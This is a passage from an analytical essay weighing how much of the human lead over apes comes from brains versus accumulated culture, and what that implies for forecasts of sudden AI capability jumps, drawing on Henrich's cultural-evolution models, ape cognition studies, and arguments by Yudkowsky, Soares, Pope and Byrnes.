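Elapsed time is a poor measure of how hard it was to enlarge the brain. Gingerich finds that brain size had a net increase of about 13 standard deviations over 3.2 million years, or 127,600 generations, which averages about 0.0001 standard deviations per generation. Yet he estimates that brain size typically changed by about 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, in either direction. If every change had been towards larger brains, the whole increase would have taken about 90 generations, or a little over 2,000 years. No real population could have kept this up, because larger brains need more food and heads have to fit through the birth canal. But the comparison suggests that the pace depended much more on how consistently selection favoured larger brains than on how quickly brains could change.

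The time available is more informative about how many improvements could have depended on one another. At 25 years a generation, 68,000 generations separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement gave a 3 per cent advantage and could begin to spread only after the previous one had reached everyone, there was time for about 78 in a row. If each could begin to spread once half the population had the previous one, there was time for about twice as many. Any number of independent improvements could have spread alongside them. Humans therefore probably don't depend on a sequence of thousands of genetic inventions that *Homo erectus* lacked. This is the best support in the record for Yudkowsky's comparison with icing.

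A short sequence of steps can still take engineers a long time if they don't know what the steps are, and the fossil record gives no way to convert generations into years of research. The order in which AI acquired its abilities gives slight support to the idea that engineers find recently evolved abilities easier. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec observed that it was easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests and draughts, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at perception and movement. His explanation was that natural selection had worked on perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought was recent. But natural selection never prepared people for draughts or intelligence tests, so people may be bad at them, and a machine can beat them without having what separates *Homo sapiens* from *Homo erectus*.

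## How much of the human advantage comes from culture

A modern engineer can do vastly more than any chimpanzee, but she learned almost everything she uses at work from other people. Arguments from the short evolutionary path between apes and humans usually attribute the human lead to better brains. If better brains do explain most of the lead, it is evidence that modest changes in design can bring enormous capability gains. If the lead comes mostly from knowledge accumulated over thousands of years, it is much weaker evidence about the returns to individual intelligence, and making an AI system somewhat more intelligent needn't bring a leap like the one from chimpanzees to humans.

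People took up farming, writing and industry without any growth in their brains, so hardly anyone denies that culture explains a great deal of the human advantage. Researchers disagree about what made humans capable of these changes, and about how much one person could do without help from earlier generations.

### Comparing children with apes

According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans differ from other apes mainly in their skills for learning from others. Children use these skills to absorb what their group knows, which leads to the much wider gap between adult humans and adult apes.

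If the hypothesis is right, toddlers, who have human brains but have not yet learned much, should be ahead of apes mainly at imitating, communicating and understanding what others intend. They should beat apes at most kinds of task if humans simply have more general intelligence.

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. According to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, there were 16 tasks, some physical and some social. The physical tasks included keeping track of a reward while the experimenter moved the cup hiding it, and picking the larger of two quantities. The social tasks included copying a demonstrated way of opening a tube, following someone's gaze, and using a pointing gesture to find a reward.

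Children and chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent of the physical trials right, and orangutans about 59 per cent. On the social trials, children got about 74 per cent right and the two ape species 33 to 36 per cent. Herrmann's group concluded that the results did not support the general intelligence view. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* restates the argument that young children's physical skills still seem to be at the level of the ancestor they share with chimpanzees.

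Equal scores could also mean that the physical tests were too coarse to detect a difference. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised that the monkeys' results were largely comparable to those of apes. If the tests can barely separate a baboon from a chimpanzee, they are weak evidence that a chimpanzee reasons as well as a child. The social tests may also have favoured the children, because a human ran all of them and the apes had to interpret another species' gestures.

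The children's age matters too. In 2014 Victoria Wobber and colleagues compared children with chimpanzees and bonobos between the ages of two and four. The two-year-old children were ahead only on social tasks, but by four the children were ahead on physical tasks as well, while the apes had hardly improved. Supporters of the cultural intelligence hypothesis can argue that the children pulled ahead because they had spent two more years learning from adults, while opponents can argue that human brains take longer to mature. Separating these explanations would require raising children who learned from nobody.

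Some biologists use the same name for a different claim, that chances to learn from others led natural selection to improve individual problem-solving too. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) tested this on zoo orangutans in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones, and they were better at solving problems under similar zoo conditions. This is a single comparison between two species that may differ in other ways. But if the claim is right, culture helped produce better brains, so nobody can neatly separate culture from brains as causes of the human lead.

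### Stranded explorers and lost kayaks

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has done much to popularise the view that individual humans are less capable than they think. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) ask readers to imagine being marooned in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, where winter months average −25 to −35 °C. Few readers could invent everything they needed in time to survive. The Central Inuit lived there with tailored caribou parkas, snow houses with heat-saving entrance tunnels, soapstone lamps that burned seal fat, and harpoons with detachable heads. They had no springy wood for bows, and probably no glue that worked in the cold and damp, so they made short bows from driftwood, horn and antler and lashed woven sinew to the backs.

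Explorers have repeatedly tested, by accident, how well people survive without local knowledge. Boyd recounts in *Culture* that Sir John Franklin set out in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage with two ships and three years of food. Ice trapped the expedition at King William Island, and all 129 men died, mainly from starvation and scurvy. Yet the Netsilik, a Central Inuit people, had lived there for centuries, and their name for the main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island, starting in 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

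The two expeditions differed in size and health as well as in what they learned. Amundsen had only six companions, while more than a hundred of Franklin's men needed food at the same time. Scurvy, and perhaps lead from their tinned food, had weakened Franklin's crew.

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better test, because they already knew how to live in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members, and the survivors followed custom and buried the dead with their possessions. The group lost its kayaks, bows and arrows, three-pronged fishing spears and the long entrances to its snow houses. The survivors and their children remembered that kayaks and bows had existed, but in forty years they could not work out how to make them. Migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced these things in about 1862, and the Polar Inuit adopted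 them at once. Their population, which had been falling, then grew.

Imitation alone does not explain why culture is so useful. Boyd and colleagues describe a model in which imitators avoid the effort of learning things for themselves. While imitators are rare, they mostly copy people who learned for themselves, so they do well and become more common. They then increasingly copy other imitators, whose information may come from someone who learned it long ago or in a different place. Imitators keep spreading until the harm from their mistakes equals the benefit of the effort they save. At that point, the average person is no better off than in a population where everyone learns alone.

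Culture therefore raises average success only if it also helps the population produce good information. People can do this by experimenting when that is easy and copying when it is hard, by making small improvements to what they copy, or by choosing successful people to copy. They don't need to understand what they are improving. In 1824 a Greenland hunter called Jens Reimer wanted to shoot from his kayak, which swung off course whenever he put down his paddle. He fastened a wooden plate to the stern to imitate a ship's rudder, but the plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him but hid their plates below the waterline because they were embarrassed by their crude work. The submerged plates held the kayak steady enough for shooting, and over the next 50 years hunters refined them into the modern keel.

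### How a small population can lose skills

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) models how a population could lose skills without anyone becoming less intelligent. Its example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while mainland Australians had almost all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, a Tasmanian site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared from the record.

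The model works as follows:

1. Each of N people has some level of skill at a task, such as making nets. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the most skilled person.
2. Most learners fall short. The typical learner ends up an amount α below the person copied, and α is larger for skills that are harder to copy.
3. Results vary, and β measures how widely. Through luck or experiment, a few learners may surpass the person they copied.
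4. The best of these learners becomes the one whom the next generation copies. A larger population is more likely to include someone exceptional.

Henrich assumes that learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The best of N results is then, on average, β(0.577 + ln N) above the typical one. Skill therefore changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

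The average level of skill stays constant when N, the number of people who learn from one another, is e^(α/β − 0.577). Below that critical size, the population gradually loses the skill. For example, suppose isolation reduces N from 4,000 to 400.

| Difficulty of copying (α/β) | Critical population | Change per generation with 4,000 people | Change per generation with 400 people |
|---|---|---|---|
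| 5 | 83 | +3.9β | +1.6β |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9β | −0.4β |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1β | −2.4β |

In the model, people keep improving at the easiest skill after isolation but slowly lose a harder one that they had been improving. Henrich finds a similar mix in Tasmania, where people made minor improvements to their stone tools while losing other technology. Because the model uses the logarithm of population size, N, a tenfold larger population always adds the same 2.3β to the change in average skill per generation. This makes a large difference only to skills that a population was losing or barely keeping.

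### Whether population size matters in practice

Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the idea in 2013 with a computer game. Players in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 could make simple arrowheads or fishing nets, which were harder to make but worth more. They first watched demonstrations and could later learn from other group members. Larger groups lost less of what the demonstrations had taught them, improved on it more often, and were more likely to keep using both skills.

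In 2014 Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues had participants pass skills down ten laboratory generations. In one experiment, people learned to recreate a picture with image-editing software, using advice from either one or five members of the previous generation. By the last generation, the least skilled person with five teachers did better than the most skilled person with one. In the other experiment, the first generation learned climbing knots from an expert. Skill declined over the generations whether people had one teacher or five, but it declined less with five.

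These experiments show that access to more people can help, but not that it always does. In 2019 Nicolas Fay and colleagues had 543 people make paper planes, some after seeing planes by one, two or four earlier participants. Flight distance improved over successive generations of participants only when each person saw one other person's planes. Those who saw planes by more people had better designs to choose from, but may have had too much to remember.

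Researchers have argued much more fiercely about real societies. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) object that Henrich's result depends on learners copying the best person available. They found no link between population size and skill in simulations where people copied only their parents or the most common behaviour, and they say parents are the main teachers in many small societies.

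Henrich, Boyd and colleagues answer in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that the original model already allowed for this. If people copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by p. Change becomes slower, but the critical population stays the same unless p is zero. They also cite evidence that people learn first from their parents and later from anyone who is clearly better, as Aka foragers in central Africa learn from great hunters. This answer seems adequate, since the result requires only a little copying of successful people.

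The evidence from Tasmania is a bigger problem for Henrich. His model predicts that a shrinking population loses its hardest skills first, but Vaesen and colleagues say that bone points are the only tools Tasmanians are known to have given up. People made these by breaking long bones and rubbing the ends on a rough surface, which was easier than making the woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes that Tasmanians continued to make. Henrich had also cited the disappearance of fish bones, but acknowledged a rival theory that the bones came from the stomachs of seals. In their reply, Henrich and colleagues deferred discussion of Tasmania to a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it.

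Comparisons between societies have given mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that considered population size alongside other possible causes, such as the risk of food shortages. Two found that larger populations had more complex tools, and six did not. Mark Collard, one of the critics, had himself found with Ruttle and other colleagues that population size predicted the number and complexity of tools in 40 farming and herding groups (*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, 2013).

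Henrich and colleagues object that a census is the wrong measure, because the theory concerns the number of people who share information, and neighbouring groups often learn from each other. This could explain why one of the two positive studies covered Pacific islands, where a census probably comes closer to that number. But this defence also makes the theory harder to refute, because archaeologists can rarely tell who learned from whom. There are also doubts about the theory itself. *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution* (Baldini, 2013) finds that the size of each learner's network and the rate of copying errors usually matter more than total population. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) finds that population matters much less when complexity is defined as how much a technology's parts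 depend on each other.

Culture is important whichever side of this dispute is right. The Polar Inuit needed inherited knowledge whether or not a population's size determines how much knowledge it can keep.

### Pinker's cognitive niche

In *The cognitive niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual reasoning a larger role. He starts from the fact that almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism, and that plants and animals have evolved defences against being eaten, such as poison, armour and speed. Humans can think of a trap or a way to remove a poison within a lifetime, while other animals overcome these defences only by slowly evolving better weapons or livers that break down poison better.

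He gives the example of Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon, who smoke armadillos out of their burrows. They find an occupied burrow by the insects around it, light a fire at the entrance, seal the other exits and listen for movement underground. Once, after they had dug several holes without success, one man tied a knot in a long vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while his companions listened for the noise. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo at once. The hunters had learned some of this technique from earlier generations but improvised some of it on the spot.

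Pinker argues that reasoning, language and cooperation evolved together because each made the others more valuable. Someone who discovers a new technique can use language to share it with relatives and allies. The teacher gives up little, because they keep the knowledge, so know-how is ideal for exchanging favours. Cooperation in turn makes language worthwhile, because people don't benefit from giving information to enemies. He thinks hominins were well placed to begin this process because they already had free hands, lived in groups and ate meat, which takes more cleverness to obtain than fruit.

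The two accounts differ most clearly over whether people need to understand what they inherit. Boyd and colleagues point to Fijian women who share taboos against eating certain toxic fish during pregnancy but give quite different reasons for them. Bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, is another example. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* explains that people have to soak and toast it thoroughly, because amounts of cyanide too small to taste can cause serious harm over time. A clever cook who skipped a step would notice nothing wrong. In experiments with puzzle boxes, children copy even visibly unnecessary steps, while chimpanzees tend to leave them out. Copying every step makes opening the box less efficient, but it is the safer habit when preparing manioc.

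In a 2019 experiment by Derex and colleagues, participants adjusted weights on a wheel to make it roll faster down a track, then passed their last designs to the next person. The wheels got faster along the chain, but people's understanding of why did not improve. So technology can improve without better understanding, at least when anyone can measure the results. This doesn't show that improvements usually happen this way, and the hunter with the vine plainly understood what he was doing.

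Pinker predicts that genes with particular effects on intelligence, language or cooperation will show signs of selection in the human lineage. He cites *FOXP2*, a gene that causes speech and grammar problems when damaged and whose human form differs from that of other apes. This evidence weakened in 2018, when Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues examined a more diverse set of human genomes and found no sign of recent selection on the gene. Selection could still have acted on it earlier, or on other genes.

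The two sides disagree less than their labels suggest. Boyd and colleagues think the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds. Pinker agrees that sharing knowledge multiplies its value. Even if he is right about the importance of reasoning, the human record doesn't show what reasoning would have achieved without language and cooperation.

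*The origins of human cumulative culture* places more emphasis on how hunter-gatherers lived. They moved often, kept ties with kin on both sides of the family, and cooperated with people who were not relatives. This gave them large networks in which ideas from many camps could combine, and made teaching and specialisation worthwhile. On this view, a social structure that other apes lacked contributed greatly to the evolution of both culture and brains.

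### Culture in other animals

In 2011, Boyd and colleagues wrote that there was no convincing case of animals gradually building up complex behaviour that no individual could learn alone. Two experiments published in 2024 came closer to providing one.

Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia a box that released peanuts. To get them, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, hold open a drawer, put the ball in and close the drawer. None managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the skill over the next two months.

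Alice Bridges and colleagues ran a similar experiment with bumblebees. A bee had to push one tab out of the way, for no immediate reward, before it could push another and reach sugar water. Untrained colonies never solved the puzzle, with up to 24 days of access. The researchers trained demonstrators by rewarding the first step and then withdrawing that reward. Five of the 15 bees paired with a demonstrator learned both steps without receiving a reward for the first.

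These experiments show that chimpanzees and bumblebees can learn from others what they fail to discover for themselves. But humans designed the solutions and taught them to the first animals, and neither species improved them. Some evidence of accumulation comes from wild chimpanzees. Also in 2024, Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues compared the tools used by different chimpanzee populations with genetic traces of past migration. Populations using the most complex sets of tools tended to have been connected by migration, as we would expect if migrants had carried techniques from one group to another.

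Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued in 2024 that human culture is special because it is open-ended, not because it accumulates. People can keep adding new kinds of tools, ideas and institutions. Morgan and Feldman conclude that other animals also have cumulative traditions and copy accurately, and that some non-genetic inheritance lasts for a very long time. For example, a young leafcutter ant queen takes a piece of the fungus that the ants farm when she leaves to start a colony. But such traditions vary only within narrow limits. Morgan and Feldman suggest that the open-endedness of human culture depends on a mental ability to build and carry out long sequences of steps with goals nested inside other goals.

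If this hypothesis is right, the cultural explanation also depends on a difference between human brains and other brains. That would partly restore the evidence for large returns to cognitive improvement, since one new mental ability could have made an enormous range of culture possible. No experiment has yet isolated this ability as the cause.

### When culture became cumulative

Stone tools give some idea of when hominins began to depend on inherited knowledge. In 2024 Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps needed to make tools from the last 3.3 million years. Tools made by other primates, by inexperienced people and by striking stones at random required at most about six steps, so Paige and Perreault treated longer sequences as a sign that toolmakers had built on the discoveries of earlier generations.

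Until 1.8 million years ago, hominin tools stayed within this range. Over the next 1.2 million years, making them took up to seven steps, barely more than the comparison tools. After about 600,000 years ago, the number rose quickly to as many as 18. The result suggests that cumulative culture began before *Homo sapiens*, perhaps in an ancestor shared with Neanderthals. It could have begun even earlier, since wooden tools and skills such as tracking leave little evidence.

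The slow change in earlier tools is hard to explain if they were fully cultural. Hominins made handaxes in much the same style for more than a million years. *The Acheulean handaxe* argues that toolmaking changed much faster after handaxes disappeared 300,000 to 200,000 years ago, and that existing theories do not explain why. New behaviour appeared in Africa between 90,000 and 70,000 years ago, and a late improvement in the brain could account for it. But much of that behaviour then disappeared for thousands of years, which is odd if its cause was genetic.

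The date of 600,000 years ago is close to the start of the last phase of brain growth in Gingerich's analysis, about 700,000 years ago. We would expect this if better tools helped hominins get the food that larger brains needed, and larger brains helped them learn to make better tools. But Gingerich's dates are too imprecise to show which came first.

### The problem of dividing credit

If brains and culture are each of little use without the other, the percentage of the human advantage credited to each depends on the method of calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that a species' ability equals the quality of its brains multiplied by its stock of knowledge. Chimpanzees score 1 for each, so their ability is 1. Humans score 3 for brains and 100 for knowledge, so their ability is 300, a gain of 299.

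| Which improves first | Gain from brains | Gain from knowledge | Brains' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brains | 2 | 297 | 0.7% |
| Knowledge | 200 | 99 | 67% |

The share of the human advantage credited to brains can be less than 1 per cent or as much as two-thirds, depending on whether brains or culture is counted first. Averaging the two results gives 34 per cent, and comparing logarithms gives 19 per cent. All these calculations are correct and use the same facts, but none identifies a true share.

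The real case is harder, because an ape brain can absorb very little human knowledge. In the early 1930s Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a chimpanzee called Gua alongside their infant son for nine months, but she did not learn to speak. Keith and Catherine Hayes later raised a chimpanzee called Viki for several years, and she learned to say about four words. Researchers also cannot measure what a healthy adult human would do without any culture, because children who grow up in isolation also suffer neglect.

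Two recent papers support the same conclusion. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) treats most learning as a mixture of trial and error and help from others, and argues that trial and error works best within arrangements such as apprenticeship. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* (2026) finds that social learning reliably takes hold only among learners of intermediate ability. Below that level, nobody's behaviour is reliable enough to be worth copying, and above it, individuals have little need to copy. Humans seem to be an exception because they are very able but still copy a great deal. The paper's explanation is that people keep changing their own environment.

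In Henrich's equation, a small difference in brains could lead to a huge difference in culture. A population of 600 with α/β equal to 7 very slowly loses a skill. If slightly better learners reduce α by 10 per cent, the population instead gains about 0.7β per generation, and after a hundred generations it is far ahead. Someone could attribute the whole lead to better brains, since nothing else changed at the start, or to culture, since almost all the skill accumulated later. In a population of 4,000 that is already accumulating the skill, the same improvement speeds up progress by only about 37 per cent.

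Forecasters need to know how much capability a system gains from greater intelligence when it already has access to human knowledge, as language models do through their training text. They can't estimate this from the step from apes to humans, because brains and knowledge both changed.

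## Whether AI systems can repeat or extend the gains from culture

A language model learns from text that people took thousands of years to produce, so it starts with much of what culture gave humanity. Some people conclude that AI has no comparable jump ahead of it. On this view, the start of cumulative culture brought a one-time gain because it crossed a threshold that can't be crossed again.

Yudkowsky sets out the following argument in order to answer it. If most of the human lead comes from greater numbers and better sharing, and sharing was a one-time gain, then better algorithms might not raise AI as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees.

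The argument is about how far AI capabilities can advance, but it also affects forecasts of how quickly they will advance. An AI system can absorb in months what people took centuries to discover. After that, it has to make its own discoveries, and its early progress is a poor guide to how fast it will make them.

### How far humans are over the threshold

Yudkowsky replies that humans may have only just crossed the threshold, and be 1 per cent of the way over it rather than 99 per cent. A human teacher needs years to pass on part of a skill, whereas an AI could copy itself thousands of times with every skill intact. He also raises the counterargument that the first 1 per cent may bring most of the benefit.

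A small model shows how this could happen. Suppose each of N individuals does one unit of mental work and can also use a fraction c of everyone else's work. Each can then draw on 1 + c(N − 1) units.

| Share of others' work that each can use | 1,000 individuals | 100 million individuals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 11 | 1 million |
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 million |

In the population of 100 million, going from no sharing to 1 per cent sharing multiplies the total by a million, and going from 1 per cent to full sharing multiplies it by another 100. A thousand individuals who share a little have a higher total than 100 million who share nothing, but even with perfect sharing, a thousand have a lower total than 100 million who share a little. Yudkowsky describes both results as possibilities that depend on the assumptions, and gives no formula.

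A further hundredfold gain would still be enormous. In a large population, the remaining gain is about 1/c, where c is how far humans are over the threshold. That is almost nothing if humans are 99 per cent over, tenfold if they are 10 per cent over, and about 3,300-fold if they are 0.03 per cent over. Yudkowsky finds the last two figures easier to believe for such a young species. Nobody has a way to measure c, so we can't tell from the model which figure is right.

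The ranking reverses in a different model, where each generation keeps a fraction r of the knowledge it inherits and adds one new unit. The stock of knowledge then levels off at 1/(1 − r) units. Raising r from 90 to 99 per cent therefore increases the stock from 10 units to 100, a larger gain than all earlier improvements in copying combined. If people lose nothing, the stock grows without limit.

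Developers can preserve what a trained network has learned by copying it exactly, but they have no equally exact way to combine what two copies have learned separately.

Yudkowsky also asks why, if crossing the threshold was a one-time gain, the printing press seems to have brought much larger gains than speech or writing. This suggests that better ways of sharing knowledge kept producing gains long after people could first share it. But industry came about three centuries after Gutenberg, and much else had changed by then. Yudkowsky replies more generally that every gain is one-time in a sense, since the steam engine can only be invented once, and that people kept finding new gains. He sees thresholds that humans have not crossed, such as expanding onto new hardware, rewriting one's own source code, and carrying out very long chains of reasoning without error. These are good reasons to doubt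 that all the large gains are in the past, but they don't show how large the next one would be.

### Soares, Pope and the sharp left turn

Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), expects a sudden jump in generality, which he calls a "sharp left turn". He guesses that some developer will eventually build an AI that generalises far beyond its training and masters physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without specific training for its most skilled feats. As a precedent, he notes that humans landed on the Moon even though natural selection never bred them for rocket engineering. Humans using machines also far outdo other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, so graphs of these measures bend sharply upwards.

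Soares thinks the AI wouldn't have to redesign itself, because humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. In a follow-up post, he adds that many of the AI's gains may come from outside its training, much as a huge number of modern human abilities are in culture and textbooks rather than in genomes.

Soares mentions the objection that culture gave humans their power and that nothing within existing culture can beat it, but he chooses not to argue the point. This leaves a serious gap in his argument. The bends in the airspeed and altitude curves came roughly 300,000 years after *Homo sapiens* appeared, so they are a precedent for what accumulated knowledge can do, but not for a new kind of mind transforming the world as soon as it exists. This history supports expecting a sudden jump only if AI accumulates knowledge far faster than people did.

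Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, tries to explain the human jump completely by claiming that humans escaped a bottleneck between generations. He calculates that if a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, during which natural selection makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters lasting culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

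The calculation treats one change in a brain as worth at least one generation of selection across a species, but the two have no common unit. It also doesn't easily explain the long period when handaxes barely changed, even though their makers presumably learned from one another. The bottleneck is only partial in other animals, as the experiments with chimpanzees and bumblebees show. Perhaps humans needed some further ability or invention before passing knowledge between generations became so productive. If so, the jump could have been sudden for a reason that Pope leaves out.

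Pope's case about AI is stronger. Developers put most of their computation into a single large model, rather than dividing it among millions of small models and deleting each one after it has learned. Researchers have tried nesting one learning process inside another. One such scheme spent 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner process than on the outer one, but later work got about the same performance with almost none of the inner computation.

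Companies generally train each leading model from scratch. But if each model uses five times as much computation as the last, all the earlier models together used only a quarter as much as the newest one (1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 and so on), so even reusing all of that work perfectly would add little. Pope attributes the jump in human capabilities to a "one-time enormous resource inefficiency" and sees no inefficiency of comparable size in AI training.

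But he counts only the computation used in training. After release, copies of a model work on a vast number of problems. Companies usually keep the network's weights fixed during this work, so whatever a copy figures out in one conversation is lost unless someone saves it, much as people's knowledge is lost when they die without passing it on. Developers already recover some of what the copies figured out by training new models on the outputs of old ones, and it is unclear how much more they could gain by doing this better.

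Pope accepts that AI could advance very quickly if AI systems sped up AI research or sought out new data that taught them useful abilities, for example by running their own biology experiments. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the jump in human abilities. He also expects the gains to be less general, because he thinks humans' broad abilities came from learning from an ever wider body of knowledge, not from a small change to the brain.

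Pope concludes from this that forecasters should not refer to evolution at all. He compares evolution to a car company whose vehicles explode because it fits landmines as hubcaps, from which other carmakers can learn nothing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that this standard would rule out almost every reference class. Pope's conclusion follows if it is certain that he has found the right mechanism and that AI lacks it. Someone who is 70 per cent sure of both should discount the human precedent heavily, but not completely.

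### Telling good ideas from bad ones

Transmission may be only part of what made culture powerful. Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that cultural progress has three ingredients: people generate and transmit ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on those without any fixed limit. He thinks Pope explains the first ingredient but neglects the other two.

Byrnes gives the example of a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with paper and pens. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, improved at chess by playing against itself, but the rules of chess determined who had won. Proof-checking software can similarly determine whether a formal proof is valid. Law, military strategy and running a business have no comparable check. People in these fields rely partly on a sense of whether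 ideas are coherent, and Byrnes points out that this sense can itself improve with practice.

Byrnes sees some truth in the cynical view that fields make very little progress without an external check on their ideas, but thinks it is much too strong, because people also need judgement to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean.

In January 2025, Byrnes thought that publicly available models did not have all three ingredients to any significant degree. A scientific community can delete a mistake from its textbooks so that the next generation never learns it, but a model that detected its own mistake could use the correction only within its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Byrnes warned that this assessment might soon be out of date.

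According to Pope, whom Byrnes quotes, a system can teach itself in any field where it is better at judging answers than at producing them. It produces many answers, scores them and trains on the best. This would let AI extend culture in some fields long before others. One comment on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* suggests that an AI that came to understand scientific reasoning well enough might suddenly learn far more from everything it had already read. The commenter offers this as an intuition and doesn't estimate how much understanding would be enough.

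Another commenter shows why much better judgement might bring only modestly faster progress. Suppose a researcher takes a week to design an AI experiment that has a 50 per cent chance of success, and an AI takes an hour to design one with a 75 per cent chance. Either experiment takes three weeks to run. The researcher averages one success every 56 days and the AI one every 28, so the AI is only twice as productive despite designing experiments more than a hundred times faster. It could succeed more often by running many experiments at once, but it would need more computers.

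### Language models as cultural technologies

Some social scientists reject the comparison between a language model and a new species. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, group large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price summarises what millions of buyers and sellers know, and people can use it without understanding the whole economy. Similarly, a language model condenses a vast body of human writing and lets people rearrange it. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is indirectly drawing on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants.

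Shalizi (2025), one of the group, describes language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". If that is right, AI could still bring large gains, as print did, but through people using it. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. They also think imitation is pointless without innovation, which requires agents who can test beliefs against a changing world and set new goals. They see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do this, but deny that scaling up current designs will produce one that does. In the essay *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi again call it a category error to see large models as early versions of self-motivated agents.

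This account explains well why language models contain so much knowledge. It is less convincing as a limit on what they can do, because whether something counts as a technology or an agent depends partly on how people use it. The same model can work like a library when it answers a question and more like an experimenter when a program lets it write code, run it and try again. Running the code gives the model information that was not in its training text.

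### Societies of agents

James Evans, who also co-wrote the 2025 article, has since proposed that AI will extend culture by forming societies. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation rather than better individual hardware. Their examples are primate groups, language, and institutions such as writing and law. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the accounting system's role in the economy.

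Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents. An agent facing a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. They want designers to draw on a century of research on teams, including how hierarchy, specialisation and organised disagreement affect results.

The argument that past leaps in intelligence were social uses history selectively. Hominin brains roughly tripled in size, so larger individual brains probably contributed to at least one leap. The claim that primate intelligence scaled with social group size conflicts with a study of self-control in 36 species, in which group size was not a strong predictor. Even if all the past leaps were social, that might be because animals had no quick way to improve their own brains, whereas developers can improve a model directly.

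Evans and colleagues also rely on experiments with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Junsol Kim and colleagues reported in January 2026 that these models often write their reasoning as an argument between several voices, although their developers had rewarded them only for correct answers. When the researchers strengthened a feature associated with conversational surprise inside one small model, the model's accuracy on an arithmetic game rose from 27 to 55 per cent. This is good evidence that self-questioning helps with that game, but weaker evidence about societies, since a single network wrote all the voices.

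Teams of AI agents do better than single agents on some tasks and worse on others. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team across 180 configurations. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, teams with a central coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. A team that disbands after each task also accumulates no knowledge from one task to the next.

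### Experiments on accumulation

*Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of accumulation itself. The experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, on three tasks. In the first, an agent had to discover a hidden sequence of digits, gaining a point for each correct guess and losing one for each wrong guess. In the second, it had to visit goals in the right order on a 7 × 7 grid while seeing only the nine squares in front of it. In the third, it had to find a short route between cities whose positions were partly hidden.

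In the version closest to passing on knowledge, an agent first trained beside an expert that sometimes made mistakes. The share of time the expert was visible fell in equal steps from 100 per cent in the first trial to zero in the last. The agent therefore had to learn from the expert without trusting it completely, and then manage alone. In the test, the best agent of each generation took the expert's place for the next generation. In a second version, closer to passing on skills, each generation trained a network from scratch.

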